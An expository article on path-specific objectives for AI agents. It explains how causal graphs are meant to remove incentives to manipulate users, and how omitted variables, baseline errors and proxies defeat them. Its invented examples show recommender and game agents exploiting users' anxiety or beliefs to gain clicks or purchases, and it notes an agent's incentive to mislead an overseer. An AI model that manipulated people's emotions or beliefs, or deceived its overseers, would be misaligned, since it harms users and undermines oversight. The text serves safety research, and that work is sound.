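# Misspecified causal graphs and unmodelled routes by which AI agents influence people

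## What a path-specific objective guarantees, and relative to which graph

A path-specific objective trains an AI agent so that it gains nothing from changing some chosen part of the world, usually something about people, such as their opinions or tastes. The standard motivating example is a recommender system. Training one to collect clicks gives it an incentive to make users' tastes more predictable, since predictable users are easier to serve, even if nobody intends this. Writing a better reward is hard because someone would have to state which tastes people ought to have. A path-specific objective lets the designer avoid that question. The designer draws a causal graph showing how the agent's actions lead to its reward, marks the human states that the agent must not use as a means, and rewards the agent only for effects that bypass those states.

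Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, proved that an agent trained in this way has no incentive to control the marked states. The theorem applies to the graph the designer draws, and it holds even if that graph leaves out one of the ways the agent affects people or divides the world into unhelpful variables. How much it protects actual people therefore depends on how the designer's graph compares with the true graph, which describes how things in fact affect one another.

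### Causal graphs and interventions

In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. The arrow leaves the size of the effect open, so the effect may be tiny. Omitting the arrow is a stronger claim, because it sets the direct effect to exactly zero.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) explains its framework with the example of a university lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. In the causal graph, the decision affects attendance, attendance affects the students' test results, and the decision also affects the results directly.

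Here, one variable "affects" another if intervening on the first changes the second, a meaning that goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Hammond, Everitt, Richens and colleagues, in *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, illustrate it with a garden sprinkler. Turning the sprinkler on today makes the grass greener tomorrow, but making the grass green tomorrow does nothing to the sprinkler today. Formally, an intervention sets a variable to a fixed value, written do(sprinkler = on), overriding whatever normally determines it and leaving every other mechanism unchanged.

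Path-specific objectives need a more elaborate hypothetical, with one intervention nested inside another. Suppose the lecturer keeps the lecture offline. The hypothetical test results are those the class would have got if attendance had changed to the level it would have reached with the lecture online, and nothing else had changed. The difference between these results and the actual ones is the part of the effect that travels through attendance. The lecturer cannot observe this difference directly, because the same class cannot take the course under both arrangements.

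A causal influence diagram is a causal graph in which some variables are labelled as the agent's decisions and others as utilities, the quantities that training pushes the agent to maximise. One can often use the diagram to work out which variables the agent has a reason to influence, even without knowing how the agent works inside.

### When an agent has a reason to influence something

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, call such a reason an instrumental control incentive: the agent can change its reward by changing the variable, so influencing the variable can serve as a means. The formal definition uses a nested hypothetical. Write U for the agent's total reward and X(d) for the value that a variable X would have taken if the agent had made the decision d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there is some situation the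 agent may face and some alternative decision d for which

E[U with X set to X(d)] ≠ E[U],

where both expectations are for that situation. In words: let the agent make its best decision, but let X alone behave as if the agent had decided differently. If the expected reward changes, the agent's influence on X matters to its reward.

The diagram alone can be enough to rule out an incentive, without computing these expectations. A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision to X and then from X to a utility. In the lecture example, attendance meets this condition because the lecturer can affect it and it affects the results. Student illness does not, because although it affects attendance, no chain of arrows leads to it from the lecturer's decision. *Incentives from a Causal Perspective* gives a similar example of a gardener,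 Mr Jones, who would like to control the weather for the sake of his lawn but has no way to do so.

The two halves of the "if and only if" differ in strength. If the graph contains a chain, some set of numbers compatible with the graph would produce an incentive, though the actual numbers might not. No set of numbers can produce one if there is no chain. Safety arguments use this second half, so they depend on the missing arrows, which are the easiest part of the graph to get wrong.

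The test remains in use. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method in which an agent optimises each step separately, and a human overseer judges where the step will lead and gives approval accordingly. For this method, the test shows an incentive to influence the current state and the current approval, but not later states or later rewards. This rules out schemes in which the agent prepares an exploit several steps ahead, but it leaves an incentive to make the overseer believe that an action will turn out well, as *MONA* acknowledges. This weakness is visible in the diagram because the diagram includes the approval.

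### Rewarding an agent for some effects and not others

The idea of removing an incentive by leaving part of an action's effect out of the score predates the 2022 paper. Farquhar and colleagues cite as one forerunner Taylor's 2016 proposal for an agent that maximises a quantity while ignoring its effect through some channel. Taylor's agent scores each possible action as though the channel behaved as it would under a separately drawn action. If the channel is the program that computes the agent's own reward, the agent has no reason to rewrite it. Taylor warned that the channel would be difficult to define precisely in any practical application, and the later mathematics has not removed that difficulty.

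Farquhar and colleagues added a treatment of many time steps, in which the protected part of the world and the rest keep influencing each other. They divide the state of the world into a delicate state, Z, and a robust state, S. The delicate state is the part for which it is hard to write a reward and in which deliberate influence can easily do harm. Their example is a person's political beliefs. The robust state is everything else, such as the bandwidth that a recommender's videos use, for which a company knows well enough what it wants to pay.

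A state Z can be hard to reward for several reasons. There may be no defensible ranking of its values, or the designers may not trust themselves to write the ranking down. The law may forbid rewarding it, as when Z is the market price of an asset and pushing it would be market manipulation. Z may also be the physical machinery that delivers the reward, so an agent that altered it would also alter the penalty for doing so. Leaving Z out of the reward formula is not enough in any of these cases, because if Z influences another state S that earns reward, the agent still has a reason to influence Z.

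The objective builds on a definition in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; originally published in 2001), which measures the effect of one variable on another along selected paths only. The method compares an action with a default. Arrows on the selected paths carry the values that result from the action, while all other arrows in the graph carry the values that would have resulted from the default. The path-specific effect is the total difference the action makes in this modified model.

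Farquhar and colleagues turn this measurement into something to train on. Let *a* be the action under evaluation, ā the default action, and Z(ā) the course that the delicate state would have taken under the default. The agent's score for *a* is

U(*a*, Z(ā)),

the return it would get by taking *a* in a world where the delicate state evolves as though it had taken ā. Strictly, the path-specific effect is this quantity minus the return under the default, but the subtracted part is the same for every *a* and does not alter which action comes out best.

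The proof that this removes the incentive runs as follows.

1. In the full diagram, each action affects the next delicate state and the next robust state. The robust state affects later delicate states, and both kinds of state affect reward. Several chains therefore run from the action through Z to the reward, and the test shows an incentive on Z.
2. Delete every arrow that enters the delicate state from an action or from the robust state, from the present step onwards. Arrows that leave the delicate state stay.
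3. In the cut graph no chain of arrows leads from the action to any part of Z. By the test, the cut graph admits no instrumental control incentive on Z.
4. By Pearl's definition, a deleted arrow carries the default value. All of Z therefore takes the values Z(ā), and maximising the path-specific objective in the real environment is the same problem as maximising ordinary return in an environment whose diagram is the cut graph. The agent's incentives are the ones that the cut graph shows.

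The fourth step matters most. The agent still acts in the uncut world, where its actions go on changing Z, and training only makes those changes irrelevant to its score. The theorem therefore allows side effects, which are changes the agent causes without being rewarded for them. Farquhar and colleagues point out that such an agent may still affect the delicate state systematically while pursuing something else.

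*Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* (Ward, Everitt, Benthall and colleagues) contrasts path-specific objectives with impact measures, which penalise an agent for altering people's preferences compared with some counterfactual. An agent penalised this way tries not to influence the user, so it may work to stop the user from developing new interests. An agent with a path-specific objective does not try to change the user's preferences or to keep them fixed. However, the objective does not prevent echo chambers and similar feedback loops, which can form without anyone intending them.

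Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition that the proof does not cover: the delicate state must be stable, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives any amount of careless handling. They hypothesise that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already live among influences pulling in many directions. Showing that a system is stable looks hard, though a counterexample can show that it is unstable. In their simulated recommender, even random recommendations shifted users' tastes.

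### The barging example

A small worked example in the same paper shows the objective in operation. An agent wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way round is slow and earns little. The short way is fast, but a person stands on it, with a river alongside. The person's position is the delicate state. The agent has three actions:

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
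|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person ends up in the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges, which earns 0, and then takes the short way, which earns 10. The path-specific objective scores the same actions with the person's position held at "on the path". Barging then earns 0, and so does the short way, even after barging, because the scoring still has the person on the path. The long way earns 1, so the path-specific agent takes it.

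With these payoffs, barging first and then walking the long way also adds up to 1. The objective leaves the agent indifferent to barging, and it takes a small penalty for delay to make it refrain. Removing an incentive for an action is therefore weaker than prohibiting it.

In a case this simple, the designer could have written a better reward. With a penalty of 11 for barging, the ordinary agent's behaviour would be worth −1 and the path-specific agent's would be worth 1. The path-specific agent gets the better result without anyone specifying the penalty, which makes the method attractive when the delicate state is a person's beliefs and nobody knows what the penalty should be.

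Farquhar and colleagues also let the agent slip, taking a random action one time in ten. Sometimes it then knocks the person into the river by accident. At the next decision the person's actual position is "in the river", the scoring starts from there, and the agent takes the short way for 10. The authors regard this as desirable, since the agent adapts to a changed delicate state without having set out to change it. (Nothing in the objective sends it to pull the person out.)

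### Choosing the baseline value

The score requires a value for Z(ā), the state that would have occurred without the action. Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to get this baseline.

The most principled option is to choose a default policy that people trust and simulate how the delicate state would evolve under it. This requires a simulation of the whole system good enough to follow a counterfactual course of events. If the designer lacks one but knows roughly how the state changes by itself, they can use a rule for that change instead, such as assuming that a user's preference for their favourite topic grows slightly stronger each day. The crudest option is to freeze the delicate state at its present value, as in the barging example, which works if the state would not have changed much anyway. Several earlier safety proposals are special cases, including one that learns a model of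 a user's preferences, freezes it, and rewards the agent according to the frozen copy.

All three ways of filling in the delicate state remove the incentive, even when the estimate is poor, because none lets the action influence the value that enters the score. If the designer instead uses the environment's real response to the agent's policy, the path-specific objective becomes the ordinary one again and the incentive returns.

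### What the proof rests on

The theorem applies only if the designer meets three conditions. One is that the baseline value must not depend on the action, even indirectly. A designer who estimates a user's "natural" mood from clicks made after the agent acted violates this condition, because the agent has already influenced those clicks.

The guarantee also requires that any arrow missing from the designer's graph be absent in reality. In the score U(*a*, Z(ā)), only the marked state takes its baseline value, and everything else responds to the real action. Suppose the action also changes a human state that the designer left out of the graph, and that this state affects the reward. If the designer estimates returns from real behaviour, the estimates include this effect as part of some permitted route, meaning one the designer chose to leave in the objective, and the agent receives full credit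 for it. Checking the proof would not reveal the error, because every step is valid on the designer's graph.

The graph must also have the right variables, since causal claims are relative to a choice of variables. This point came up in the discussion under the introduction by Hammond and colleagues, where one reader imagined a lawn that needs water only when a violet cube lies on it, with a sensor to switch the sprinkler on. Somebody lays down a cube painted in a fine mixture of red and blue. It looks violet to the person but doesn't register as violet in the sensor, so the sprinkler stays off and the grass dies. The reply was that the person and the sensor are dealing with different variables because they measure differently. An agent's model, the picture of causes and effects that a trained agent acts on, can differ from the designer's graph in the same way. It may contain a proxy variable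 that moves together with the delicate state and is equally useful for prediction.

The choice of what to count as one agent can also change the result. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) discusses a common design in which one component, the critic, predicts the reward for each action and another, the actor, chooses the action. The test shows no incentive to manipulate the state of the environment if the diagram treats the two as separate agents, but it does show one if the diagram treats them as a single agent. The software and environment are the same in both cases, so a designer who drew only the first diagram would miss the incentive.

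### Why experiments cannot settle it

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge most of this. Their list of practical obstacles begins with graph discovery. To compute the objective, a designer must define the graph and its variables, which they call difficult in real settings "where it is unclear how to carve up reality". They also note that designers must be able to observe the delicate state at least partly, which is hard for beliefs, and that deciding what counts as delicate is an ethical decision. The remaining obstacle, estimation, is less obvious because one might expect a large enough experiment to solve it.

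Pearl illustrates the basic difficulty using the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The manufacturer is considering removing the headaches and wants to know how well the drug would then work. An experiment to find out would have to give each patient the drug while holding their aspirin intake at what it would have been without the drug. This means testing the same people twice, once treated and once untreated, which a randomised trial with two groups does not do. In this simple case one can calculate the answer without the second test, provided that no hidden common causes interfere.

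The substitute stops working with longer chains. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) showed that it fails exactly when the action reaches some variable by an open path, and that variable has both an open and a blocked path onward to the outcome. They call this variable a recanting witness because it must take the value it would have with the action along one path and the value it would have without the action along the other. In their medical example, the drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which affects survival both directly and by leading doctors to give antibiotics. Finding the effect of AZT with antibiotics held at their no-AZT level requires knowing what each patient's pneumonia would be both with and without AZT.

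Two imaginary populations show why no experiment can supply this. Each contains three equally common kinds of patient, who either do or do not show some response:

| Kind of patient | First population: untreated / treated | Second population: untreated / treated |
|---|---|---|
| A | no / yes | yes / yes |
| B | yes / no | yes / no |
| C | yes / no | no / no |

In both populations, two thirds of patients respond when untreated and one third when treated, so every possible trial gives the same figures. But a third of the patients in the first population respond only when treated, while nobody in the second does. Avin and colleagues then add an outcome that occurs if the response is present along either of two paths, and otherwise occurs with probability 1/2. When one path carries the treated response and the other the untreated one, the outcome has probability 1 in the first population and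 5/6 in the second. The path-specific effect therefore differs between the two populations, even though no amount of experimental data can distinguish them.

An agent that acts over several steps has this problem. Its action changes the robust state at the next step. That state affects reward by permitted routes, but it also affects the following delicate state through an arrow that the objective cuts, so it is a recanting witness. With only one step, every cut that matters starts at the action itself, so the problem does not arise.

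*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) still treats the affected quantities as generally impossible to estimate without further assumptions about how the data were generated. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) describes the kind of assumption that would be enough, which is that certain variables are independent across different counterfactual worlds. Nobody observes the same person in two such worlds, so the assumption has to come from theory.

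Farquhar and colleagues answer that the designer can make the needed assumption true in a simulated environment. They are right, and they ran their experiments this way. But a simulator contains only the causal links that somebody wrote into it, so the question of whether the graph is complete remains. If the simulated users cannot become anxious, for example, the simulation will never show the agent benefiting from users' anxiety.

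A designer who relies on the theorem can therefore fail to prevent unwanted influence in three ways. First, the graph may omit a route through a human state that nobody listed, in which case the objective fully rewards influence along that route. Second, the trained agent may act on a model with different variables from the designer's, so that holding the listed state at its baseline value does not neutralise what the agent is using. Third, the influence may follow a route that the designer permitted because the agent's useful work depends on it, which can happen even if the graph is entirely correct.

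## A constructed example: a news feed whose graph leaves out anxiety

An invented example shows what happens when the designer's graph leaves out a human state. It builds on a diagram in *Agent Incentives*, where the posts a recommender shows affect the user's opinions, and both posts and opinions affect clicks. Everitt, Carey and colleagues suggest that a recommender might exploit this influence through emotion, because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so posts that stir strong feelings may get more clicks. But the diagram has no variable for emotion. One could count emotion as part of opinion, but a designer who measured opinion by asking users about politics would miss it.

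In the invented version, an agent shows the user either a plain post or an alarming one. Opinion is 1 if the user has adopted the view that alarming posts promote, and 0 otherwise. Anxiety is 1 if the user is worried and 0 if not. The plain post leaves both at 0 and the alarming post sets both to 1. Expected clicks are

0.2 + 0.3 × opinion + 0.4 × anxiety.

The designer's graph has arrows from the post to opinion, from opinion to clicks, and directly from the post to clicks. The designer takes the direct arrow to represent the appeal of the post itself. The graph leaves out anxiety. In the true graph, the post affects clicks only through opinion and anxiety, so the designer's direct arrow consists entirely of the post's effect on clicks through anxiety.

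### What the agent does

The designer marks opinion as delicate and uses the plain post as the default action, so opinion's baseline value is 0. The table compares the resulting objective with an ordinary one and with one that also treats anxiety as delicate.

| Held at baseline | Score of plain post | Score of alarming post | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.9 | Alarming |
| Opinion | 0.2 | 0.6 | Alarming |
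| Opinion and anxiety | 0.2 | 0.2 | Either |

Holding opinion at its baseline removes 0.3 from the alarming post's score, as the designer intended. The post's remaining advantage of 0.4 comes from anxiety and is enough to make the agent choose it. The user's opinion then shifts from 0 to 1, so the outcome for the user is the same as under the ordinary objective.

The theorem still holds. If the agent posts alarm but opinion behaves as if the post had been plain, the score stays at 0.6, so the agent has no control incentive on opinion. If anxiety instead behaves as if the post had been plain, the score drops to 0.2, so the agent has a control incentive on anxiety. The shift in opinion is a side effect of an action the agent takes to influence anxiety.

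Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, uses the term "impact incentive" for this kind of influence. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves that variable away from where some baseline policy would have left it, whether or not the movement earns reward. A graph allows an impact incentive whenever the variable and some part of the reward both lie downstream of the agent's decision, even if no chain of arrows runs from the variable to the reward. Opinion meets this condition in the news feed even after the designer has removed it from the score. Carey describes a similar case, in which the most persuasive videos happen to be the ones that users would have clicked on anyway.

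A better estimate of the baseline would not help. If the designer wrongly set opinion's baseline to 1, the scores would be 0.5 and 0.9, still 0.4 apart. Carey writes that to use a path-specific objective, a designer must know either the agent's own causal model of the manipulation or how users' preferences evolve naturally. The news feed's designer meets the second condition, knowing that opinion stays at 0 without the agent's influence, but the agent still posts alarm.

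Once the designer also holds anxiety at its baseline, the two posts tie. As in the barging example, any small disadvantage would break the tie. If alarming posts lost 0.01 clicks because a few users found them tiresome, the agent would choose the plain post.

The size of this cost, *c*, also determines whether the original path-specific objective, which holds only opinion fixed, changes the agent's behaviour. The ordinary agent posts alarm if *c* is below 0.7, and the agent with opinion held fixed does so if *c* is below 0.4, so the objective makes a difference only when *c* lies between 0.4 and 0.7. The harm done by an omission thus depends on how strong the missing route is compared with everything else that affects the choice.

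One could instead penalise the agent for any change in opinion. Carey recommends such an impact measure when the designer has a clear idea of how the variable should behave and wants to prevent any drift. In the news feed, a penalty above 0.7 for shifting opinion would make an otherwise ordinary agent choose the plain post. This would also spare the user the anxiety, but only because opinion and anxiety change together in this example. A third post that frightened people without persuading them would score 0.6 and incur no penalty, so the agent would choose it over the plain one.

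### Where the omission sits

Some omissions from a graph don't do this kind of damage. The next table gives the scores for four omissions. In every row except the first, the designer has listed anxiety and holds it at 0, so a complete graph would produce a tie.

| Missing from the designer's graph | Plain post | Alarming post |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, between the post and clicks | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| An arrow from friends' comments into opinion | 0.2 | 0.2 |
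| An arrow from the post to opinion's baseline, over two rounds | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| An arrow from opinion to bookmarks | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Suppose that users forward alarming posts to their friends, and that the friends' comments also push the users towards the new opinion, which the designer did not think of. The score stays the same, because the designer replaces opinion with its baseline value however the real opinion came about. An extra arrow into a variable that the designer already holds fixed therefore cannot restore the incentive.

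The omission may still lead the designer to simulate the baseline incorrectly. If opinion makes some posts more appealing than others, this can cause the agent to choose a post that suits the user less well, though the agent still gains nothing by moving the opinion. The designer may also underestimate how easily opinions shift as a side effect, and so judge the delicate state to be more stable than it is. If the comments also attract clicks by themselves, they form a separate route from the post to the reward, and the designer has the same problem as with anxiety.

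A designer can unknowingly let the baseline depend on the agent's action, which the theorem forbids. Suppose the feed runs for two rounds and opinions persist from one to the next. At the start of each round, the designer measures the user's opinion, holds it at that value for the round, and computes a score. The training algorithm then adds up the scores, as reinforcement learning algorithms normally do.

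In round one the measured opinion is 0 and either post scores 0.2. If the agent posts alarm, the opinion measured at the start of round two is 1, and whatever the agent shows next scores 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. If it posts the plain item, round two scores 0.2. The totals are 0.7 and 0.4, so the agent gains 0.3 in round two by changing the user's opinion in round one. Over ten rounds, the same early alarm would add 0.3 in each of the nine later rounds, or 2.7 altogether, which would outweigh a far larger penalty than the 0.01 that broke the tie before.

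The designer can avoid this by keeping the round-one baseline for all the return credited to the round-one decision, including the part that arrives in round two. Both totals are then 0.4. Measuring the opinion again before the round-two decision does no harm, because the new value enters the scores of both round-two posts equally. The freezing method of Farquhar and colleagues works this way. The faulty version differs from it only in how the program adds up the scores.

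The feed also records which articles the user bookmarks, and bookmarked topics bring the user back for more clicks. The designer regards this as good service and leaves the effect in the objective. But users bookmark more articles once they have adopted the new opinion. Suppose opinion has a total effect of 0.3 on clicks, of which 0.2 passes through bookmarks. The designer holds opinion at 0 but takes the bookmarks from the user's real behaviour. After an alarming post, those bookmarks reflect the user's shifted opinion, and the post scores 0.4.

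If the graph had included the missing arrow, the designer would have calculated the bookmarks the user would have made with an opinion of 0, and the scores would have tied at 0.2. Holding a variable at its baseline means using that baseline value to calculate everything the variable affects, and a designer can do this only along arrows in the graph.

When the graph leaves out anxiety, the agent has no incentive on opinion, which the designer marked as delicate, but shifts it as a side effect. With the baseline and bookmark errors, the agent does have a control incentive on opinion, a difference that would matter to anyone relying on the theorem.

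### Simulated clicks and real ones

How much the missing variable matters also depends on where the clicks in the score come from. Suppose the designer writes a simulator by hand, in which clicks are 0.2 + 0.3 × opinion and posts have no other effect. With opinion held at 0, both posts score 0.2. The incomplete graph does no harm here, because the simulator leaves out anxiety too.

This protection is easily lost when the simulator or the agents are adjusted using real clicks. A designer who compared the simulator with real users would find that it predicts 0.5 clicks for an alarming post when users actually produce 0.9, and would naturally add 0.4 to the simulated appeal of alarming posts. The simulator would then fully reward making users anxious, although it still has no variable for anxiety. The same thing happens if a company trains several agents in the original simulator, tries them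 on real users, and keeps whichever gets the most clicks. An agent that happened to break its tie in favour of alarming posts would win by 0.9 to 0.2.

If the designer uses live clicks from the start, the effect of anxiety is in the data. An alarming post gets 0.9, the designer subtracts the 0.3 due to opinion, and 0.6 is left. A predictor fitted to past logs gives the same answer, provided the logs include some cases in which post and opinion came apart. Say they include plain posts shown to users who already held the opinion, which got 0.5 clicks, and alarming posts that frightened users without persuading them, which got 0.6. Then the formula that fits all four combinations of post and opinion is

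0.2 + 0.3 × opinion + 0.4 × (1 if the post is alarming).

The coefficient that belonged to anxiety has moved to the post. The predictor is perfectly accurate, and no check of its accuracy on similar data would suggest that a variable was missing. (If the logs contained no such cases, the data could not separate the two effects. A formula that credited the whole 0.7 to opinion would fit just as well, and holding opinion fixed would then remove the incentive by luck.)

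*Causal Persuasion* (2026) studies how one party can mislead another by choosing which variables to reveal. It contains a general result about models that omit some variables but remain consistent with the data on the others. Such a model must show the same variables as correlated as the true model does, and it may leave two variables unconnected only if some set of the other listed variables makes them independent. In the news feed, knowing the user's opinion does not make clicks independent of the post, so a model without anxiety has to connect post and clicks in some other way. A well-fitted model therefore still includes the influence of anxiety, but attributes it to the "direct" appeal of the post, which the designer has decided to reward.

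Carey uses a pair of simple models to show why data on the listed variables cannot correct the mistake. In both, a decision D is either 0 or 1, and a second variable W copies it. The reward is W + D in one model and 2D in the other. The two models produce identical records of D, W and the reward under any policy, but the agent has a control incentive on W only in the first, where W affects the reward. Telling the models apart would require changing W without changing D. In the news feed, the corresponding experiment would alter users' anxiety separately from the posts they saw, and nobody would plan it without first suspecting that anxiety mattered.

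*Agent Incentives* proposes a frozen model of the user's preferences, which handles part of the problem by replacing real clicks with predicted ones. Everitt, Carey and colleagues warn that the prediction must describe the user as they were before earlier posts changed their opinions. They suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would receive if the system offered it individually.

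Whether this would work in the news feed depends on when a post affects the user. If a post's effects on opinion and anxiety show up only when the user sees the next post, then an alarming post offered individually gets 0.2 clicks, the same as a plain one. The incentive to influence either state disappears without anyone having to list anxiety. This is an advantage over holding named variables fixed, because the method blocks everything that carries over from one post to the next. But if an alarming headline worries users at once and they click because they are worried, the individual post already gets the extra clicks and the predictor learns to predict them. Headlines probably work this way quite often.

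### How much of the graph follows from the design

The example assumes that designers might leave something out of the graph. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues) acknowledges that its method needs known causal relationships, but says this is less difficult than it looks, because "causal relationships often follow directly from the design choices" made for an agent and its objective. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives an earlier version of the idea, pointing out that different algorithms and training set-ups lead to different diagrams. A designer can therefore compare the incentives of two systems before building either.

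The news feed lets us test this reply one arrow at a time. The designer decides what the agent observes, whether the reward comes from real or predicted clicks, and how the program adds up scores. These decisions settle some arrows, which the designer can check by reading the code. Reading the code would have caught the baseline error, because the program uses a measurement taken after the first post in the second score. The reply is half right about bookmarks, since the code shows that bookmarks enter the score but not that people bookmark more once their opinions have shifted. No code in the system refers to anxiety. The arrows from posts to anxiety and from anxiety to clicks are facts about people, and they would be the same whatever design the company chose.

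Even an agent's inputs are only partly under the designer's control, because what they reveal depends on the society. The other main example in *Agent Incentives* is a university's system for predicting applicants' grades from their gender and high school. The diagram assumes that race affects which school a student attends and that gender does not, so the system has an incentive to respond to race, through the school, but not to gender. In a country with many single-sex schools, the conclusion about gender would be wrong, because gender would also affect which school a student attends.

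Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, derive a graph from a more realistic recommender, using a design common in the research literature. The state is a record of the user's recent clicks, for example by category and time period. The action is the next item to recommend, and the reward comes from comparing the click record before and after. The graph contains states, actions and rewards but no variable for what the user thinks, so a designer looking for delicate states would find nothing to mark.

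To show that the graph is incomplete, Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system has identical records for the two and would predict the same response to an article on federal politics, but Alice is more likely to read it. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a variable for the user's hidden interests and opinions, with an arrow from it to the next click record and an arrow from each recommendation to the later hidden opinions. They argue that no practical redesign of the recorded state would easily remove the link between hidden opinions and clicks.

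The two added arrows have different kinds of support. The story of Alice and Bob shows that hidden opinions affect clicks, and a company could look for the same pattern in its data by checking whether users with identical records respond differently. The story does not show that recommendations change opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans base that arrow on the intuitive idea that what people read may alter their interests, which is plausible but does not come from the design either.

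Carey repeats the design-choices reply in his thesis but acknowledges that a designer sometimes knows too little about the causal structure to apply the graphical tests at all. The reply is most convincing when the designers built the delicate state themselves, as with the program that computes the reward. It is least convincing for beliefs and moods, which path-specific objectives are most often meant to protect.

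Given this uncertainty, a designer might sensibly draw any arrow that could exist, because extra arrows tend to be less dangerous than missing ones. *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026) includes a test from a different setting, where the task was to bound a causal effect. With the correct graph, the outermost bounds were 0.01 and 0.41. One false extra arrow widened them to −0.23 and 0.59, and two widened them to −0.35 and 0.67. The wider ranges still contained the correct one but no longer showed whether the effect was positive. Similarly, in a path-specific objective, cutting an arrow into opinion that does not exist in reality does no harm.

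Drawing more arrows helps only with states that someone has thought of. The designer could try to cover the rest with one variable that stands for everything about the user, much like the hidden variable that Kasirzadeh and Evans add. This variable would include anxiety by definition, but the designer would have no measurement of it from which to set a baseline. Holding it fixed would also remove too much, because posts earn clicks by producing some reaction in the reader. Every post in the news feed would score 0.2, including one that users clicked on because it answered a question they had. To reward that post, the designer would have to decide which reactions should count, and so would again have to list human states individually.

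## A mobile game: when an unlisted variable carries the same influence

In the news feed, anxiety caused clicks, but the objective did not account for it because the designer had not listed it. An unlisted variable can also undermine the objective without causing any of the reward. It only has to correlate with the delicate state, so that a learned predictor can use it as a substitute. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) shows this with a mobile game.

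The game picks an opponent for each new player and earns money when the player buys equipment. In a manipulative version, which Armstrong and Gorman take from a patent, the game matches the newcomer with a stronger player who carries an expensive weapon. The newcomer loses, concludes that the weapon decided the match, and buys one. The agent's decision is the choice of opponent, and its reward is what the newcomer spends. The delicate state is the newcomer's belief about which weapons work best.

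The designer uses the method that Carey and colleagues proposed for news posts, and scores each opponent by what the player would have spent with their original ranking, everything else being equal. Armstrong and Gorman object to "everything else being equal". Just as a partial derivative has no definite value until someone says which other variables stay constant, "restore the original ranking" is ambiguous until someone says which variables keep their post-match values. One candidate is the player's knowledge of how to play. A match changes this knowledge, but the designer's graph doesn't list it and includes its effect in a direct arrow from opponent to purchase.

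### Two swords

Suppose the shop sells a longsword for 5 and a flaming sword, with sparkles and sound effects, for 20. (The prices are invented, as the original example has none.) The swords are equally good, players use them the same way, and newcomers know this at the start. The agent can choose between two equally skilled opponents, one with each sword.

The player learns from either match that a sword is useful. After losing to the longsword, the player still ranks the swords equally and buys the cheaper one, but after losing to the flaming sword, the player overrates it and pays 20. An ordinary agent therefore picks the opponent with the flaming sword. With the ranking restored to its original value, the predicted purchase is 5 after either match, so the agent gains nothing from misleading the player.

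Knowledge is the same after both matches, so it cannot account for one player paying 5 and another 20, and the predictor has to use the ranking. But the example works only because Armstrong and Gorman assume that the match affects spending through ranking and knowledge alone. A predictor that also received the opponent's weapon as an input could predict the prices just as well from the weapon, and it would then still predict 20 after the designer restored the ranking.

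### A sword and a mace

In a variant of the game, a flaming mace replaces the flaming sword. It also costs 20 and is exactly as effective as the longsword, but it needs a different technique. A player who loses to the mace overrates it, as before, but also begins to learn how to fight with one, so the player's knowledge and ranking of the weapons change together.

The table compares two predictors of what the player will spend. One relies on the ranking and the other on the knowledge.

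| Player's knowledge | Player's ranking | Actual spending | Ranking predictor | Knowledge predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sword technique | Weapons equal | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mace technique | Mace better | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Mace technique | Weapons equal | Never observed | 5 | 20 |
| Sword technique | Mace better | Never observed | 20 | 5 |

To score the mace opponent, the designer needs the third row, where the player has learned mace technique but still thinks the weapons are equal. The ranking predictor gives 5, the same as for the longsword opponent, so the incentive disappears. The knowledge predictor gives 20, so the agent chooses the mace opponent, as it would have if the designer had never changed the objective.

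We cannot tell from the game's records which predictor is right. Every player who faced the longsword belongs in the first row, and every player who faced the mace belongs in the second. Both predictors are perfectly accurate for all of these players, and would remain so if more players were recorded.

Suppose that the ranking is in fact the only cause of the purchase. A designer's graph with no arrow from knowledge to spending would then be correct, but an agent scored by the knowledge predictor would still pick the mace. The knowledge is a proxy variable. It tracks the ranking in every match the agent sees, and the predictor extends that pattern to a hypothetical case where it fails. (If players really do buy the mace because they can now use it, 20 is the right prediction. The designer then has to decide whether selling weapons by teaching people to use them is acceptable.)

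Many other predictors fit equally well. Let ranking and knowledge each be 1 after the mace match and 0 after the longsword match. Then any formula of the form

5 + 15*w* × ranking + 15(1 − *w*) × knowledge

reproduces the observed prices. With the ranking held at 0, the mace opponent scores 20 − 15*w*, which beats the longsword opponent's 5 whenever *w* is below 1. A common training technique favours small coefficients among formulas that fit equally well. It would split the weight evenly, making *w* one half and the mace opponent's score 12.5. If the predictor had three such proxies available instead of one, the ranking would carry only a quarter of the weight and the score would rise to 16.25.

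### When the combination is merely rare

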